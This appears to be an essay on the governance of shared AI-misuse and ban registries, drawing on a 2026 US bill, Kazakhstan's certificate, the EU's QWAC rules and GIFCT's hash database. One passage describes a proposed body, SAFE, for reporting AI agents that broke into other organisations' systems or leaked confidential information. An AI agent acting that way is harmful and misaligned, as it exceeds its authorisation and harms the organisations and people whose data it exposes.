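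In July 2026, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to make the law clearer. The bill would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain severe AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The companies would have to prove that security was their only purpose and limit other uses of the information. This part of the bill does not permit boycotts or price-fixing.

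A second part of the bill would cover agreements to limit the release or use of AI. Companies would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what restriction they planned. The bill's explicit bar on boycotts applies only to the information-sharing part, so companies might argue that a joint ban on a dangerous customer qualifies under the second part. The department would have to keep their notice secret, and the customer might never learn of the agreement.

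The bill would do little for most registries in this field, because a list of stolen corporate code or ordinary fraudsters would usually fall outside its six categories of risk. Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its authors helped to develop the proposal. Others are more suspicious of AI companies that want legal protection for working together. Two Law360 articles, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* and *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, report the Federal Trade Commission chair's doubts and a lawsuit by AI users. The doubts and the lawsuit concern joint limits on AI development, not warnings about misuse, but a company's lawyers will probably consider them.

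### When one company's mistake becomes everyone's

Separate decisions protect users from mistakes, because somebody whom one provider wrongly bans can go to another. Suppose that five providers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000 every year, that their mistakes are independent, and that one person has an account with all five. The chance that at least one provider bans this person is:

1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

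Suppose a person who has done nothing wrong has accounts with five AI providers. If the providers decide on bans separately, the person will almost certainly keep at least four accounts. If they copy one another's bans, the person has a 0.5% chance of losing all five by mistake. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, because providers look for similar behaviour. But copying would still make each mistake much more harmful. Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, and if other companies had copied those bans, they would have had to reverse them too.

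Providers can keep most of the benefit of sharing by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate. The receiving company would look for misuse in its own records before banning anyone, and would delete the warning after a few months if it found none. Investigating first would be too slow to stop some attacks, so a provider might also pause a few dangerous capabilities while it checks.

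### Kazakhstan's certificate

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told their customers to install a government root certificate on their phones and computers. Browsers normally accept a root that the user adds, because employers add their own roots to inspect traffic on their networks. Once somebody installed the government's root, equipment on the national network could pose as Facebook or Gmail, read that person's messages and pass them on. Censored Planet, a research project at the University of Michigan, found that the system intercepted traffic to at least 37 domains, mostly social media and communication services.

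The government said the certificate protected against fraud and hacking, and later called the interception a test. The interception stopped in early August. Two weeks later, Google, Apple and Mozilla blocked the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. The government tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the browser makers blocked that one too.

The browser makers overrode both a government and, formally, their own users. This was easy to justify because people who had to install the certificate to reach ordinary websites had not really chosen it, and because the certificate could cover any website, far more than fraud prevention required. Still, four US-based organisations decided what another country's government could do on its own network, and they could do the same to a government with better reasons.

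A government could put similar pressure on a contributor to an AI registry. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule was meant to guard against this kind of pressure. AI providers could also limit a government's entries to users in its own country. This would stop one government from setting the rules for everyone else, but it would not protect people in that country.

### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

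The EU has tried to reduce the browser makers' power by law. Its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and related services created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the person or company behind a website. National supervisors approve the authorities that issue QWACs. Few websites adopted them, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed making browsers recognise them and show users the name.

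Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the dispute in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* from documents and 15 interviews, although nobody from the browser makers or the Commission agreed to take part. The dispute became much more heated in 2023, after a draft leaked from the negotiations. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against the draft. OpenSSF (2023), an open-source software security group, signed a joint industry statement warning that the rules were likely to weaken security across the internet.

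The critics mainly feared interception. A government that controlled an approved authority could have it issue a false certificate for Gmail, and browsers would have to accept it. They also feared that browsers could no longer remove a bad authority. Mozilla argued that the draft would force browsers to suspend their root store policies, and the Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) pointed out that those policies were in some respects stricter than the draft's requirements.

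This second fear had some basis. *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, a post on Bozho's tech blog, gives the example of Certinomis, a French authority that Mozilla had distrusted but that was still on the EU's list. Of the 146 authority certificates on that list for QWACs, 115 were in at least one major root store, but no major browser or operating system maker trusted the other 31.

Supporters replied that the EU's authorities answer to the law, whereas browser makers mostly set and enforce their own rules. Accredited assessors audit each approved authority at least every two years. Supporters also argued that showing a verified legal name would help people recognise fraudulent websites, and that a few foreign companies should not decide on their own which European authorities can do business. The accountability argument is good, but the fraud argument is weaker because studies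 found that people often ignored earlier name displays, which browsers had dropped by 2020.

The final text, adopted by the EU in April 2024, is milder than the critics feared. Browsers must recognise QWACs and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, but the law's introduction states that this does not affect browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure connections and check domains. A browser maker with well-founded security concerns about a particular certificate or group of certificates can act against those certificates immediately, but must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the authority's approval in place, it asks the browser maker to end its measures.

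A 2025 technical standard allows two ways to use a QWAC. In the first, the QWAC also secures the connection, and the authority that issued it must be on both the EU's list and the browser's. In the second, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and a separate QWAC supplies the owner's name. The second method largely answers the interception objection, because someone with only a false QWAC could show the wrong name but could not decrypt traffic.

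The law is in force, so the dispute is now about how browsers should apply it. Dikshit and colleagues found that many of the claimed risks and benefits depend on choices that have not yet been made. They knew of no official guidance on how browsers should display the names, and the standard leaves open whether QWACs must appear in transparency logs. Without that requirement, it would be harder to catch an approved authority that gave a website's name to an impostor.

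An AI registry could use the same separation. A government could confirm that a firm is a licensed security tester, and each AI provider could decide what that firm may do with its models. The government would have a recognised role but could not force providers to grant permissions.

### How the terrorist-content database widened

GIFCT's database began with a narrow rule about United Nations sanctions, which GIFCT has since broadened. The first change came in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Members could then also add hashes when GIFCT's Operating Board declared a serious incident involving online content (GIFCT, 2021). GIFCT next added the manifestos of attackers, who rarely belonged to any listed group (GIFCT, 2022). The current rules also cover web addresses that lead to qualifying material.

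GIFCT (2025) describes the result as a move from lists to behaviour. At the end of 2024, about 91% of the 2.3 million hashes were labelled by type of behaviour. Of those labels, 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts and 2% for imminent, credible threats. Members had also added material from attacks at an American high school and a bank, though a bank shooting is not obviously terrorism. GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* reports that members discussed a shared collection of terrorist audio at the 2025 meeting.

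This widening has a good defence, because the original rule left out far-right attackers. GIFCT presents the later expansions partly as a way to correct a one-sided focus on Islamist extremism, and it consulted outside experts before the larger changes. But each addition, though reasonable, made the next one easier to justify, and "glorifying" is much harder to define than membership of a listed group.

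In a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar evelyn douek called groups of platforms that decide together what to remove "content cartels" and warned that they tend to spread from clear cases to disputed ones. Nobody outside GIFCT's consortium could see what was in its database or who had added each entry, and no independent body could check an entry or hear a challenge. If one platform misclassified a picture, the shared database made the mistake much more likely to reach the others.

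Her essay also includes evidence for sharing. JustPaste.it, a website run by one man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State supporters. He could not easily moderate Arabic text and might have had to remove all of it. Joining GIFCT gave him a more precise tool. But she also describes how a French police unit wrongly identified more than 500 pages at the Internet Archive as terrorist propaganda, including a collection of Grateful Dead recordings. If a platform had trusted that notice and added the recordings to a shared database, other platforms might have removed them too.

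GIFCT has since become an independent non-profit, commissioned a human rights assessment, published its categories and given members a way to disagree with a hash. Its board had consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, but GIFCT reports that members elected Discord and Twitch to join them for 2026.

These changes address part of the criticism, because outsiders now know the rules and the rough contents, but they still can't see which company added an entry. By the end of 2024, members had given feedback on only about 2% of hashes. They nearly always agreed with the entry, but they may have chosen easy cases. An outside audit like NCMEC's would be difficult because GIFCT stores no pictures or videos and the companies eventually delete their copies. The database can therefore contain hashes that nobody can check.

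### Who appoints, pays, adds and audits

A registry's legal form says less about its independence than four practical questions:

| Form and example | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who can add entries | Who can audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: Chrome's root program | Google | Google | Authorities that Google admits | Anyone can inspect logged certificates |
| Industry body: GIFCT's database | Member companies | Mostly member companies | Members that sign its sharing agreement | Members can comment on hashes, but outsiders can't see the items |
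| Independent non-profit: the IWF | Its board, with most trustees from outside the industry | Mostly member companies | The IWF's own assessors | Inspectors whom the IWF invites |
| Public agency: the EU's list of approved authorities | National governments | Public budgets, with authorities paying for their own audits | Authorities that a national supervisor approves | Accredited assessors |

Companies pay for most of the work in three of the four examples. At GIFCT, member contributions totaled about $3.2 million in 2024, and the top tier starts at $750,000. A company giving that much supplies nearly a quarter of the total, so at most four can have done this. Nothing suggests that any of them has used its contribution to influence an entry, but GIFCT would struggle to replace the money if one threatened to leave.

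The IWF also depends on company funding, but its own staff decide on every entry, so a funder can't add a picture on its own. This separation is probably the IWF's most useful feature for an AI registry to copy. A public agency has steadier funding and a legal duty to the public. But it is the worst choice where people most need protection from their government, and its procedures may be too slow to respond to a compromise like eMudhra's.

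In August 2026, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a new body called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the plan, described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report cases in which an AI agent broke into another organisation's system or leaked confidential information, as well as some near misses. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and explain their repairs within 90 days.

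Governments could join SAFE only as "non-controlling observers", which would make it harder for one of them to run it. Companies might also report more openly if a regulator could not direct the investigation. But this rule would not stop the companies, which would be reporting on their own products, from capturing SAFE. Whether SAFE could publish an embarrassing finding about a major member would depend largely on who appoints its board and pays its staff.

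SAFE would also have less direct power than a registry, because a report wouldn't block anyone. If it later turned its findings into a list of dangerous agents for companies to block, it would need rules for adding and challenging entries, which an incident-reporting body can do without. Its founders could reduce the risk of scope creep by requiring a public consultation and a new vote before any such change.

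### Signs of capture that outsiders could measure

Outsiders rarely see the conversation in which a funder or a minister asks for a favour, but they could look for its effects. The operator could publish four sets of figures without revealing any secret entry:

| Figures | Possible sign of capture | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entries and matches, by contributor and category | One company's patterns mostly block its competitors' customers | They copied its code |
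| Requests the operator rejected, by who made them | It never refuses a funder or a government | Their requests are well prepared |
| Entries reversed after complaints, with the time taken | Complaints about funders fail more often or take longer | Funders make fewer mistakes |
| Entries in categories added since the start | New categories soon outgrow the original one | The threat has changed |

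Rejected requests are especially useful because they show whether the operator ever refuses anyone powerful. In a hypothetical registry, the operator rejects 8% of requests from ordinary contributors but none of the last 50 from its largest funder. If the funder's requests were no better than the others, the chance of seeing no rejections would be 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. That would be a good reason for an auditor to read those 50 requests, though it would not prove favouritism, because a large company may have a careful legal team that helps it write better requests.

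Existing registries publish only some of these figures. GIFCT gives the share of hashes with each label but does not break them down by company. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* says 317,101 images and videos were added that year, a total that can show the list is growing but not who influences what goes on it.

The figures also miss some kinds of influence. A funder that helped write the rules may never need to make a request that breaks them, so the operator should also publish who proposed each rule change and how the board voted. If a government orders that its requests be kept secret, the operator could still publish the total for each category, including entries made under secret orders. Journalists and courts could then ask about any sudden rise.
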